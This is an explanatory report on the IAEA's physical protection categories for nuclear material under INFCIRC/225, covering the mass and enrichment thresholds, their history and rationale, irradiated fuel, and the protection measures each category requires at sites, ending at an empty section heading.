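# Physical protection categories for nuclear material

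## Why nuclear material is protected by category

Governments use three physical protection categories to decide how heavily to guard nuclear material against theft. Category I material gets the heaviest guard and Category III the lightest. The category depends on the element, the enrichment (explained below) and the mass of the material. Physical protection means the guards, barriers, detection, access control and armed response used to prevent theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities.

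The reference text is a set of recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/225. It dates from the 1970s, when governments began to worry that someone other than a government might steal material for a nuclear weapon. The current text is the fifth revision, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011).

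INFCIRC/225 is not binding on its own. Three Australian regulators, Everton, Bayer and Carlson (2010), explained in *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* that it gets its force from other instruments. Every agreement under which Australia sells uranium obliges both parties to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material, and the United States and Canada have similar clauses in their agreements. A US export regulation, reproduced on FindLaw, requires protection "at least comparable" to the fifth revision in any recipient country. The drafters of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty in the field (in force since 1987), also took their category table from an early revision. Changing the table would therefore disrupt a good deal of trade law, which probably helps explain why the IAEA has kept so much of it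 for so long.

The rest of the text is less settled. IAEA member states decided in 2024 to revise it along with the agency's other top-level security guidance, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit.

### The materials

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are variants of an element that differ in atomic weight. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, and also refers to the resulting percentage. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent. By convention, uranium enriched above the natural level but below 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is called highly enriched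 uranium (HEU).

Plutonium and uranium-233 also matter, and neither occurs in nature in useful amounts. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and uranium-233 forms the same way from thorium, another heavy metal. US law groups plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as special nuclear material (SNM).

The theft of nuclear material is more serious when the thief has less work left to make a weapon. Someone who steals ordinary reactor fuel would still have to enrich it. Uranium isotopes are almost identical chemically, so separating them takes an industrial effort that whole states have struggled with and that a criminal group could hardly improvise. With HEU or separated plutonium, a government has already done the industrial work. Mass also matters because a chain reaction needs a minimum quantity. A few grams from a laboratory are not enough for a weapon,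 though a thief could collect grams from the same place for years. For these reasons, a couple of kilograms of plutonium put a site in Category I, while a fuel store can hold tonnes of ordinary LEU and stay in Category III.

### Theft and sabotage

The categories apply only to theft. Sabotage, an attack on a facility or on material in place, is graded instead by the radiation dose that a release could give people nearby.

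Materials often rank in opposite order for theft and for sabotage. Spent fuel fresh from a reactor contains plutonium, but its intense radioactivity would make it very hard to steal and disastrous if dispersed. A container of unused HEU would be valuable to a thief but only a modest radiation hazard to the neighbourhood. Early versions of INFCIRC/225 did not clearly separate the two dangers, but the fourth revision, published in 1999, did so and gave sabotage its own chapter.

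US rules also treat sabotage and theft separately, and a proposal before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, could relax the sabotage rules for some reactors while keeping the theft rules. The NRC's *modernizing security requirements* (2026), published that June, is the security part of a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025. Guards at a power reactor must currently be able to prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of the spent fuel. Under the proposal, an operator could instead aim to keep the radiation dose from any release below a set limit. If the operator's analysis showed that an attacker could not cause a dose above that limit, even with no guards and no action by staff, most of the reactor security rule would no longer apply. The rules against fuel theft would still apply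 where relevant, because a reactor that poses little danger to people nearby may hold fuel worth stealing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for tighter reactor security, opposed the sabotage provisions but welcomed the stronger theft protection for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), a fuel usually enriched to between 5 and just under 20 percent that many new reactor designs need. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, attacked the sabotage provisions as a way to save reactor owners money while tolerating releases larger than that of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. An argument about whether nuclear security is getting "weaker" can therefore stall until the parties specify whether they mean security against sabotage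 or against theft.

### Protection and safeguards

Physical protection is also easy to confuse with safeguards, the international checks by which the IAEA verifies that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The resolution on Iran that the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted in November 2025 was a safeguards matter because it dealt with what the Iranian state had declared and what inspectors could confirm (IAEA, 2025). Physical protection, by contrast, is the state's work to guard the material against thieves, terrorists and malicious employees.

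The IAEA has much less power over physical protection than over nuclear material accounts, which it inspects under treaty. It does not enforce protection but offers advice, including visits by foreign experts who review a country's arrangements. It has run more than 100 of these missions since 1996, more than half of them after the 2011 revision of its protection recommendations, according to NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026).

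Safeguards and physical protection are easily confused because the word "safeguards" is sometimes used for both. The bilateral treaties that make INFCIRC/225 binding are called safeguards agreements, although the clause that does so is about guards and barriers. In the United States, "safeguards information" means sensitive details of a site's security. The two also overlap somewhat, since an operator who does not know how much material is in storage can neither satisfy an inspector nor notice a theft.

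### The graded approach and the design basis threat

The categories are based on the graded approach, under which the strength of protection should match the threat, the nature of the material, and the consequences of theft or sabotage. The IAEA's board adopted this approach in 2001 as one of twelve fundamental principles of physical protection. An amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 2016, made those principles part of treaty law.

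The category of nuclear material indicates how serious its loss would be, but deciding whether protection is adequate also requires knowing who might attack. The design basis threat is the official description of the adversary that a protection system must be able to defeat. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* sets out a method for producing one. Police and intelligence agencies assess which groups have the motive and means to attack. The authorities then decide which attacker operators must plan for, including details such as numbers, equipment, skills and inside help. Operators design their protection to defeat that attacker, and regulators check whether it would. For Category I material, the check can include a force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attack team tests the real guards. The state has to rely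 on its own forces against anything stronger than the design basis threat.

The design basis threat is practical because a government can change the assumed attacker without rewriting the whole system. Everton and colleagues pointed out that the draft of the fifth revision, the first since the attacks of September 2001, did not contain the word "terrorism". The drafters did not need it, since each state could include terrorists in its own threat description. The revision also let states use a looser threat assessment, without a detailed profile of the attacker, for amounts or types of material with low sensitivity. Designing against a fully specified attacker takes resources, which may not be justified for a few grams of material.

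A design basis threat can also be wrong or focus on the wrong people. NTI notes that insiders took part in nearly every nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known, and argues that the 2011 text covers them too briefly. A system that watches the perimeter is poorly suited to stopping employees who have a badge and a plausible reason to be there. The NRC's design basis threat, like most, concentrates on non-state attackers, yet armed forces have recently attacked nuclear plants in wartime, and site guards cannot be expected to hold off an army.

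### Why tiers

The first reason for protecting nuclear material in tiers is cost. US rules now require at least ten armed responders at each power reactor site. Filling ten posts day and night takes several times ten salaries, and alarms, barriers, training and exercises add to the cost. The NRC estimates that its 2026 proposal would save industry and the agency between $45 million and $52 million a year. That figure includes savings from changes to drug testing and paperwork, so it does not isolate the cost of guards, but it reflects only a reduction in requirements, and the full cost is far higher. University laboratories with a few grams of plutonium would have to close if they all needed this kind of protection.

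A single moderate standard for all nuclear material would be affordable, but it would protect the most dangerous material too weakly. The risk from a holding is commonly estimated by multiplying the likelihood of an attempted theft, the likelihood that the attempt succeeds, and the harm that would follow. Guards mainly reduce the second. Suppose that losing one holding would do a hundred times as much harm as losing another, and that attempts on the two are equally likely. For the risks to be equal, an attempt on the first must be a hundredth as likely to succeed. A uniform standard makes the chances of success roughly equal, so nearly all of the risk remains with the more dangerous material. In practice the difference in risk would be even larger, because a thief who faces the same protection everywhere will choose the most valuable material.

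This is a reason for protection to rise with the danger, but it does not explain why there are three steps. A continuous scale would match the danger more closely but would be nearly impossible to run, because a site either has an armed response force or does not, and inspectors and operators need a rule that gives them the same answer. A laboratory can determine the element, enrichment and mass, so a supplier in Canberra and a customer abroad can agree on them without sharing intelligence about terrorists. This is much of the reason the table works in trade agreements.

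A holding just below a category threshold gets noticeably lighter protection than one just above it, although the two are almost equally dangerous. The three measurements also omit other factors, such as whether the material is pure metal or scattered thinly through waste, so the US Department of Energy also grades the material's attractiveness.

The only way to avoid the whole expense of protecting the material is to hold none of it. More than 20 countries have pledged not to use highly enriched uranium (HEU) in new civilian facilities, and two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since eliminated their stocks. INFCIRC/225 has no explicit guidance on this option.

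### The other "Category 1"

US rules also define "Category 1 and Category 2 quantities of radioactive material", with Arabic numerals. These belong to a different scheme, in Part 37 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 37), which covers 16 listed radioactive materials, including the cobalt-60 and caesium-137 found in medical and industrial equipment. The scheme addresses the risk that someone might use these materials to expose people to radiation or spread contamination. It does not address nuclear explosions, and a Category 1 source may contain no uranium or plutonium.

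The scale is also different. The NRC (2026) estimated that there were about 80,000 such quantities in medicine, industry and research when it proposed loosening Part 37 in April 2026. The proposed changes suit holders such as hospitals and radiography firms. Holders of Category 2 quantities would no longer have to check every week that the material is still there, and regular security refresher training would take place every three years instead of every year. A separate NRC proposal would amend both Part 37 and the licensing rules for special nuclear material, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026), so a single document can cover both schemes.

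### The cases

Cases are the best way to judge how well element, enrichment and mass indicate the danger of nuclear material. The IAEA table is the simplest attempt to categorize material by these properties, and the measures attached to each category show what a higher category requires of a site or a shipment. Canada and the United Kingdom both start from that table, so their rules show how much discretion it leaves to a national regulator. The US Department of Energy holds weapons material in many forms, and its system tests whether grading material by attractiveness improves on using mass alone. The NRC's attempt to give credit for dilution tests the same idea at civilian sites. HALEU, which can be enriched to just under 20 percent, calls the 20 percent threshold into question. An employee's thefts at the Luch institute in Russia in 1992 and a break-in by peace activists at the Y-12 plant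 in Tennessee in 2012 test whether a correct category helps when the accounting or the guards fall short. The last case is the weights of AI models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers and researchers want to base the security of weights on what the model can do. Mass is no guide here, because a thief who copies the file has the whole model.

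## The IAEA table: how material type, enrichment and mass set the category

The table below gives the categories from the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225. It follows the copy in US export regulations, NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, with the wording shortened.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 15 g, up to 500 g |
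| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 5 kg | over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 10 but under 20 percent | – | 10 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above natural but under 10 percent | – | – | 10 kg or more |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 15 g, up to 500 g |
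| Irradiated fuel | – | fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, from thorium, or from uranium with under 10 percent fissile content | – |

Every row except the last covers unirradiated material, meaning material that has never been in a reactor or has been in one but gives off radiation at or below a set level. Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment and contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. "Fissile content" is the share of isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction.

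### Reading the rows

Plutonium and uranium-233 have the same mass limits, which don't depend on enrichment. Two kilograms of either is Category I, and 16 grams is enough for Category III.

The limits for plutonium apply to the whole element, so two kilograms from power reactor fuel falls in the same category as two kilograms made for weapons, although the mix of isotopes is quite different. IAEA safeguards inspectors treat plutonium the same way. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains this as a matter of policy, since any grade of plutonium could in theory be used in an explosive, even if some grades would work badly. DFAT raised the possibility of splitting plutonium into several classes by isotopic make-up, but worried that a new scheme would make inspections too rigid.

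Uranium-235 has three rows because enrichment varies widely. At 20 percent or more, the material is HEU, and Category I starts at 5 kg of uranium-235. Between 10 and 20 percent, there is no Category I, and Category II starts at 10 kg. Below 10 percent, the only category is III, which also starts at 10 kg and has no upper limit. The biggest change between rows is at 20 percent, which matters most for HALEU.

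Forsberg, Hopper and colleagues (1998) gave a rationale for the three bands in *Definition of Weapons-Usable Uranium-233*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They described uranium enriched above 20 percent as directly usable in weapons. Uranium between 10 and 20 percent would need further enrichment, which they judged to be beyond non-state groups but within the means of many countries. Below 10 percent, the enrichment plant required would be so large that it would be very difficult to hide.

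This explains the 20 percent line well, but it is a less obvious reason for the 10 percent line. The table is meant to guide protection against thieves, and according to the Oak Ridge account, a criminal group could not enrich either material. The 10 percent line makes more sense if the thief might be working for a government or hoping to sell to one.

### Counting the uranium-235

The uranium limits are easy to misread. They apply to the uranium-235 in the material and not to the total weight of uranium, so the operator has to multiply before looking anything up:

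mass of uranium-235 = mass of uranium × enrichment

A research site with 6 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent has 6 × 0.93 = 5.58 kg of uranium-235. The material is Category I because its enrichment is above 20 percent and it contains more than 5 kg of uranium-235.

A fuel plant has 250 kg of uranium enriched to 4.95 percent, which is near the top of the range for ordinary power reactor fuel. That comes to 250 × 0.0495 = 12.4 kg of uranium-235, more than twice the amount at the research site. But the enrichment is below 10 percent, so the material is Category III.

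If the plant had only 150 kg of the same uranium, that amount would contain 7.4 kg of uranium-235. The row starts at 10 kg, so the material would have no category.

The same arithmetic gives the weight of uranium at which each limit applies. At 93 percent enrichment, Category I starts at about 5.4 kg of uranium. At exactly 20 percent, it starts at 25 kg. At 4.95 percent, even Category III starts only at about 202 kg. These weights exclude the oxygen in uranium oxide, which is used as fuel in most power reactors and is about 12 percent oxygen by weight.

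The IAEA's *Guidance and considerations for implementation of INFCIRC/225/Rev.3* (1997) gives regulators two examples in which the mass of uranium-235, rather than the total mass, sets the category. Research reactor fuel weighing 15 kg at 20 percent enrichment contains 3 kg of uranium-235 and is Category II, while 10 kg at 90 percent contains 9 kg and is Category I.

### Below the table, and adding up

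Amounts too small for Category III have no category, and neither do natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in any quantity. A footnote to the table still recommends protecting these materials in line with "prudent management practice".

The IAEA guidance of 1997 interprets the phrase as normal industrial security and safety practice, with no special physical protection. The same standard can apply to nuclear material in waste if the material is of no further use for nuclear work, is unlikely to disperse, and cannot practicably be recovered, for example because the waste is sealed in glass. The table has no row for waste, so an operator who went by mass alone could end up putting armed guards around material that a thief could not use.

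Because the limits are set by mass, the category also depends on which material is counted together. An operator could split 6 kg of uranium-235 in HEU equally between two buildings, each of which would be Category II on its own. The 1997 guidance suggests adding up the material in all the buildings within a small area, which would make this site Category I. Similarly, two neighbouring stores that each hold 7.4 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 4.95 percent, are below the Category III threshold separately, but their combined 14.8 kg is Category III. The guidance does not define "small area", so the regulator has to decide how far apart two buildings must be to count separately.

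A large site, however, does not have to protect every area at the level required for its most dangerous room. The second revision of INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1989), let the authorities identify a part of a facility that holds material of a different category and protect it at a different level.

The table has no formula for combining amounts of different materials. If a vault contains 1.5 kg of plutonium and 4 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, each is Category II by its own row. US rules have an equation for combining them.

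### The plutonium-238 exemption

The plutonium row covers all plutonium except material with more than 80 percent plutonium-238. This isotope gives off a great deal of heat, which makes it useful as a power source on spacecraft but seriously complicates its use in a weapon.

The exemption is broader in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026) excludes such plutonium from its definition of "nuclear material", so the treaty does not apply to it. The plutonium is still highly radioactive, and a state can protect it under its rules for radioactive sources.

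### Irradiated fuel

Fresh power reactor fuel enriched to 4.95 percent is Category III at most. Under the last row of the table, the same fuel becomes Category II once it has been in a reactor, even though it is then far more dangerous to handle. The likely reason is the plutonium that has formed in it. According to a note in the table, the row is based on the needs of international transport, and states may choose a different category for fuel they use, store or move domestically.

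If fuel was Category I or II when fresh, a footnote lets a state lower it by one category while it gives off more than 1 gray per hour at 1 metre with no shielding. (The gray is the unit of absorbed radiation dose.) Specialists call this effect "self-protection". HEU fuel for a research reactor, for example, can drop from Category I to Category II after use.

Under the 1997 guidance, the preferred way to establish the dose rate is to measure it under water in the storage pond, one fuel element at a time if possible, and then work out what it would be at 1 metre in air. Operators can also calculate the dose rate from the fuel's design, original contents, time in use and cooling time.

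Cooling time matters because the reduction ends once the radiation level falls to 1 gray per hour. The fuel then counts as unirradiated again, and the HEU fuel goes back to Category I. On a literal reading, very old power reactor fuel would also count as unirradiated. Its plutonium would then come under the 2 kg limit, and a store of such fuel could move from Category II to Category I through radioactive decay alone. DFAT described a similar problem in safeguards, where inspectors had no numerical threshold for irradiated fuel at the time, and asked whether fuel that had lost its self-protection should get closer attention.

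#### Would the dose stop a thief?

The main objection to the reduction is that 1 gray per hour would not stop a determined thief. Someone standing a metre from the fuel for an hour would absorb about 1 gray. That could make them ill, but fatal doses are usually several times higher, and death typically follows days or weeks later. The radiation would deter a thief who wants to live and profit from the theft, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who expects to die anyway.

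This objection had some effect after the attacks of September 2001. Everton and colleagues trace the one-category reduction to the first revision of INFCIRC/225, in 1977, and describe how the fifth revision qualified it. If a state's threat assessment or design basis threat includes attackers willing to die, the state should "carefully consider" whether to lower the material's category because of its radiation. The relevant test is whether the dose would incapacitate attackers before they finish, which is much stricter than whether it would harm them.

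Everton and colleagues thought this small change might affect industry more than anything else in the new text. Material at a site that had relied on self-protection could return to Category I, which would require major changes to the site's security. They also expected that many sites had already accounted for suicidal attackers.

The reduction can reasonably be defended. Irradiated fuel needs shielding and special handling equipment, and its radioactivity makes the useful material harder to extract later. A thief who did not care about dying would still face these problems, as would any accomplices. The reduction is also optional and lowers the category by only one level, so fuel that starts in Category I still gets at least Category II protection.

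The reply is less convincing for research reactor fuel, which is the fuel the reduction mostly applies to. A power reactor assembly typically weighs hundreds of kilograms, and moving it takes a crane and a heavy shielded container, but ordinary power reactor fuel is not Category I or II when fresh, so the reduction does not apply to it. Research reactor fuel is generally smaller and lighter, so the case for lowering its category depends much more on the dose itself. A dose rate of 1 gray per hour is a weak basis for doing so if the state's own assessment includes attackers who are willing to die.

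The drafters left the table's footnote unchanged and put the warning that qualifies it elsewhere in the text. A reader who has only the table, as in the NRC's appendix, will see the permission to reduce the category but not the warning.

### From the 1970s to the fifth revision

The IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection in 1972. A revised version became INFCIRC/225 in 1975 (Lackner, 2025, *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*), and further revisions followed in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2011.

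The Convention, from the same period, opened for signature in March 1980. It mainly covered nuclear material in international transport. Parties had to protect shipments to agreed levels, help one another recover stolen material, make theft and related acts crimes, and prosecute or extradite suspects. Everton and colleagues describe its provisions as mostly about which material to protect, with little on how to protect it. The table, which the negotiators took from the 1977 revision, was therefore central to the treaty.

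A 2005 amendment extended the treaty to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The Convention and the amendment are the only binding international agreements on the physical protection of civilian nuclear material and facilities, according to an IAEA text in Energy Jobline's *Marking a Milestone* (2025).

The masses have hardly changed. The 1989 table has the same 2 kg and 500 g for plutonium and uranium-233, 5 kg and 1 kg for HEU, and 10 kg for the two lower enrichment bands. According to the preface to the 1989 revision, a number of IAEA member states had asked for a review of the table as soon as possible, and at the latest before a conference on the Convention due in 1992, but the next revision, published in 1993, had the same masses.

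The lower end of the table did change. In 1989 Category III had no fixed minimum for plutonium, uranium-233 or HEU. A footnote exempted anything less than "a radiologically significant quantity", and each state had to decide what that meant. The Convention already had a minimum of 15 g. The IAEA adopted the same figure in its 1993 revision, which it began partly to bring its recommendations into line with the treaty. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, which also had no minimum in 1989, now has one of 1 kg.

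A fixed number is easier to apply, since a laboratory with 10 g of plutonium now falls below the lowest category everywhere. It also changed the meaning of the lower limit. Plutonium is thousands of times more radioactive than uranium-235, gram for gram, so a single limit of 15 g for both can hardly reflect radiation hazard. It makes more sense as a cut-off for amounts too small to matter to someone collecting material for a weapon.

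The treatment of irradiated fuel also changed. Under the 1989 text, it kept the category of the fresh fuel, apart from the one-level reduction, so used power reactor fuel would have been Category III or lower. The present table puts such fuel in Category II, as the Convention's table does. That match probably explains the note about international transport, which was the Convention's main subject.

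A footnote to the 1989 table let a state choose any category for plutonium, regardless of quantity, if it saw a credible threat of someone deliberately scattering the material. The present table has no such footnote, and its plutonium limits relate only to the danger of a nuclear explosive.

### Why these masses

There is little published explanation of why the limits are 2 kg and 5 kg. The 1989 revision states that a category should depend on the material's type, isotopic composition, physical and chemical form, dilution, radiation level and quantity. It then presents the table without a calculation connecting these factors to the limits. The 1997 guidance, which was meant to clarify points that regulators had found obscure, does not derive the numbers either.

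Some of the relations between the limits are easier to explain. Forsberg and colleagues describe uranium-233 as similar to weapons-grade plutonium for a weapon designer, which fits with the two having the same limits. The higher limits for HEU fit with the general understanding that a weapon needs more HEU than plutonium or uranium-233. But the limits are all round numbers, which suggests that negotiation influenced them at least as much as physics did.

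Forsberg and colleagues write that physics provides no sharp boundary between uranium that can be used in a weapon and uranium that cannot, and that the 20 percent enrichment line came from a mixture of technical and political judgement. A country with long experience of weapons might in theory build one with uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, but they considered such a design impracticable.

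The 1989 list also includes two factors that the table leaves out, dilution and physical and chemical form. A regulator who wants to give credit for either has to go beyond the table.

### The gap for uranium-233

A given mass of uranium-235 can fall into a less strict category as its enrichment drops, but the category for uranium-233 depends only on mass. For example, 100 kg of uranium made up of 3 percent uranium-235 and 97 percent uranium-238 contains 3 kg of uranium-235, which is too little at that enrichment for any category in the table. If the 3 percent were uranium-233 instead, the material would be Category I, because 3 kg exceeds the 2 kg threshold.

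Forsberg and colleagues argued that dilute uranium-233 has no rule of its own for historical reasons, because nobody needed one. Enriching uranium is expensive, so the nuclear industry had good reason to use fuel with as little uranium-235 as possible, and to want lighter security rules for it. Uranium-233, by contrast, comes out of irradiated thorium almost pure, and diluting it is an extra step that hardly anyone had a commercial reason to take. The United States had only about 2 tonnes of it, mostly for research.

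By 1998 the US government was looking for ways to dispose of surplus weapons-usable material, but radioactive waste sites did not have the guards that Category I requires. Doctors were testing a cancer treatment with bismuth-213, which comes from the decay of uranium-233. India and some other countries were also interested in thorium as a reactor fuel. In each case dilution could make the material unsuitable for weapons, but under existing rules the owner would still have had to pay for the same guards.

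The Oak Ridge proposal was to treat uranium with less than 12 percent uranium-233 as low-enriched, provided that the rest was uranium-238. Forsberg and colleagues chose 12 percent so that such uranium would be at least as hard to use in a weapon as uranium with 20 percent uranium-235. For uranium that contains both isotopes, they proposed a single test:

(mass of uranium-233 + 0.6 × mass of uranium-235) ÷ total mass of uranium < 0.12

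With no uranium-233, the test gives the familiar limit of 20 percent uranium-235, since 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. Uranium with 6 percent uranium-233 would pass if it also had 8 percent uranium-235 (0.108) but fail if it had 11 percent (0.126). The proposal also included enrichment bands for uranium-233 parallel to those for uranium-235.

The argument for consistency is strong. If dilution with uranium-238 makes uranium-235 unsuitable for weapons, it is hard to see why the table should ignore dilution of uranium-233. The 12 percent figure is more open to doubt because it rests on the same judgement as the 20 percent line for uranium-235, so anyone who thinks that line is too generous should think the same of 12 percent for uranium-233. Dilution would also increase the amount of uranium to process, so an owner would have to weigh the saving on guards against the extra cost.

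The proposal did not find its way into the IAEA table. The fifth revision came out 13 years later with the uranium-233 row unchanged.

### The next revision

Member states agreed in 2024 on a sixth revision of INFCIRC/225, after a review that began in 2019 concluded that the document needed only limited changes. Lackner writes that experts held their first drafting meetings in early 2025. WNTI (2025), an industry body for nuclear transport, listed the revision as in progress that September.

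The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the formal plan for the work, schedules drafting until February 2027 and comments from member states between July and October of that year. Publication is not planned until the second quarter of 2029.

The plan does not list the category table among its changes. It calls for clearer definitions, more consistent terms and new text on subjects such as computer security, insiders and new technology, mostly through edits to individual sentences and paragraphs. The drafters are also to consider which IAEA document should cover the theft of nuclear material for dispersal, a danger that the plutonium footnote addressed before it was dropped.

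Caution about the table is understandable because so much nuclear trade depends on it. According to the plan, it isn't only bilateral agreements that use INFCIRC/225. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, also uses it as the standard of protection for certain exports. Lackner, who favours modest changes, points out that all member states will have to agree to them. She adds that some agreements require the parties to follow all future revisions, while others cite a particular one. If the IAEA changed the masses, the same shipment could therefore fall into different categories under different agreements until governments updated them.

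The strongest pressure for a change comes from HALEU. NTI wants the new text to define HALEU and explain how its protection should differ from other material's. It has proposed an IAEA research project in which regulators, technical experts and operators would study the risks of theft and sabotage for different enrichments, forms and quantities. The results would inform how the IAEA categorizes the fuel.

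## What each IAEA category requires at a site and in transport

Operators must keep higher-category material in more heavily protected areas, and most of the other requirements follow from that. Category III material needs at least a limited access area, where the operator controls who comes in. Category II material needs a protected area, which is inside the limited access area and surrounded by a physical barrier. Category I material needs an inner area inside the protected area, with a hardened room or enclosure for storage. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), a guide to applying the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225, sets out this layout.

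The table below summarises the main recommendations for material in use and storage. Each category also includes the measures for the categories below it.

| | Category III | Category II adds | Category I adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Limited access area | Protected area | Inner area, with a hardened room or enclosure |
| Barriers | None specified | Barrier around the protected area | Further barriers close to the material, and vehicle barriers at a distance |
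| Detection | A means of detecting intruders | Perimeter sensors and a staffed central alarm station | Alarms on the inner area, constant surveillance of people inside it, backup for the alarm station |
| Entry | Controlled | Few entry points, identity checks | Separate control of the inner area, with a record of who enters |
| Searches | None specified | People, vehicles and packages at the protected area | Further searches at the inner area |
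| Checks on staff | Left to national policy | Trustworthiness check for anyone without an escort | The same check for the inner area |
| Response | Guards or a response force to deal with intruders | Guards day and night, with secure links to the response force | – |
| Testing | Evaluation to a minimum set by the regulator | Regular performance tests, including the response | Exercises at least once a year |

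Protection changes more between Category III and Category II than between Category II and Category I. The IAEA's guide lists its recommendations by function, and those for delaying an intruder, assessing alarms, searching for prohibited items and running a central alarm station begin only at Category II. Category I mostly adds a second layer of the same functions closer to the material. The main exception is constant surveillance of people authorized to be there.

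INFCIRC/225 gives no fence heights, guard numbers or response times for any category. Regulators and operators have to work those out for each site.

### Category III

The fifth revision introduced the limited access area. Everton and colleagues expected it to change little in practice, because the ordinary site fence that most nuclear facilities already have counts toward the requirement. The area also puts some distance between the public and the boundary of any protected area inside it.

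The operator needs some way to detect intruders and enough guards or outside help to deal with them. The operator also needs to protect keys and electronic access lists against tampering. The IAEA does not ask for barriers that would delay a thief until help arrives, which is reasonable because a thief could not use the material without collecting much more of it or enriching it further.

### Category II

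A site holding Category I or II material should be able to interrupt a theft in progress. Sensors have to detect the intruder, and barriers have to slow the intruder down. After the first alarm, guards or police have to arrive before the intruder can finish the theft.

If an intruder sets off a sensor and needs ten more minutes to take the material and leave, the response force can stop the theft only by arriving within those ten minutes. Time the intruder spent before the alarm does not help, because nobody was on the way yet. The IAEA therefore advises placing sensors and barriers next to each other, so that an intruder meets the barrier immediately after detection.

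The central alarm station is a permanently staffed room where operators assess the cause of alarms and call the response force. It should normally be inside the protected area, with an uninterruptible power supply and more than one way to communicate. For a small laboratory, staffing this room day and night is probably one of the largest costs of reaching Category II.

The protected area should have as few entry points as possible. People, vehicles and packages are subject to search. Only people whose trustworthiness the authorities or the operator have checked can enter without an escort, so visitors and temporary workers need one.

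### Category I

The inner area, which holds the most dangerous material, has its own alarms, entry controls and searches, and the hardened room further delays intruders. Vehicle barriers stand some distance from the inner area. The alarm station's functions need to continue in an emergency, for example from a backup station elsewhere on the site.

Someone should be watching whenever people are in the inner area. A common method is the two-person rule, under which nobody works alone and each person can see what the other is doing. This matters because comparing intruder and response times does little to protect against employees, who can steal in many small steps, as the thief at Luch did. The IAEA therefore also relies on material accounting to reveal gradual losses.

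The state can decide whether guards should deny thieves access to the material, stop them before they finish the theft, or contain them within the site. Containment can work against theft because the material is still on the premises, but it would not help against sabotage, where the damage is done on the spot.

The risk of sabotage can also require stronger protection than the theft category does. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor is Category III at most, yet the plant needs a protected area because an attack on it could release radiation. Equipment and radioactive material that an attacker could use to cause a serious release belong in a vital area inside the protected area. If a room is both an inner area and a vital area, the operator must apply both sets of measures.

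### Prescribed measures and performance tests

A regulator can turn these recommendations into national rules using a prescriptive or a performance-based approach. Under the prescriptive approach, the regulator tells the operator what to install, and inspectors check that it is there. Under the performance-based approach, the regulator sets an objective, usually to defeat the attacker described in the design basis threat, and the operator proposes a system that can meet it. For example, a site whose barriers delay attackers only briefly could compensate with a very fast response.

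The prescriptive approach is easier to use because inspectors can work from a list and the state does not have to give operators sensitive information about possible attackers. But a site can comply with every rule and still be unable to stop an attack. The IAEA points out that the state is mainly responsible for such a gap, because the operator only has to make each prescribed measure work.

Performance-based rules require the operator to show that the whole system works. Both the regulator and the operator need security expertise, and the operator must be able to keep the threat information secret. The quality of the design basis threat also limits how well the system protects the material.

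The IAEA leaves the choice to each state, but it ties some requirements to the category:

- For Category I, the rules should be based on a design basis threat even if the regulator prescribes every measure.
- For Categories I and II, it recommends performance testing of individual measures and of the whole system.
- For Category III in a place with a low threat, it considers prescription particularly suitable.

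A state can combine performance-based and prescriptive rules in many ways. For example, it can use performance-based rules for its most dangerous material and prescriptive rules for the rest, or it can prescribe a few measures everywhere, such as the protection of sensitive information, and use performance tests for the rest.

The tests include trials of individual sensors and barriers, computer simulations, tabletop discussions of imagined attacks, and force-on-force exercises. Everton and colleagues noted that the fifth revision was the first to mention force-on-force exercises explicitly. For Category I, that revision recommends exercises at least once a year and gives force-on-force as an example. The IAEA's later guide allows comprehensive exercises to be less frequent, but at least every two to three years. A site can follow both recommendations by running smaller exercises in the years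 between.

The IAEA considers the probability of an attack very difficult to quantify and suggests that planners may assume an attempt will happen. Risk calculated this way, called conditional risk, is an upper bound on the real risk. It is useful for comparing two designs for the same vault, but less useful for deciding how much a country should spend on guards, because that decision depends heavily on how likely an attack is.

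### Which material counts together

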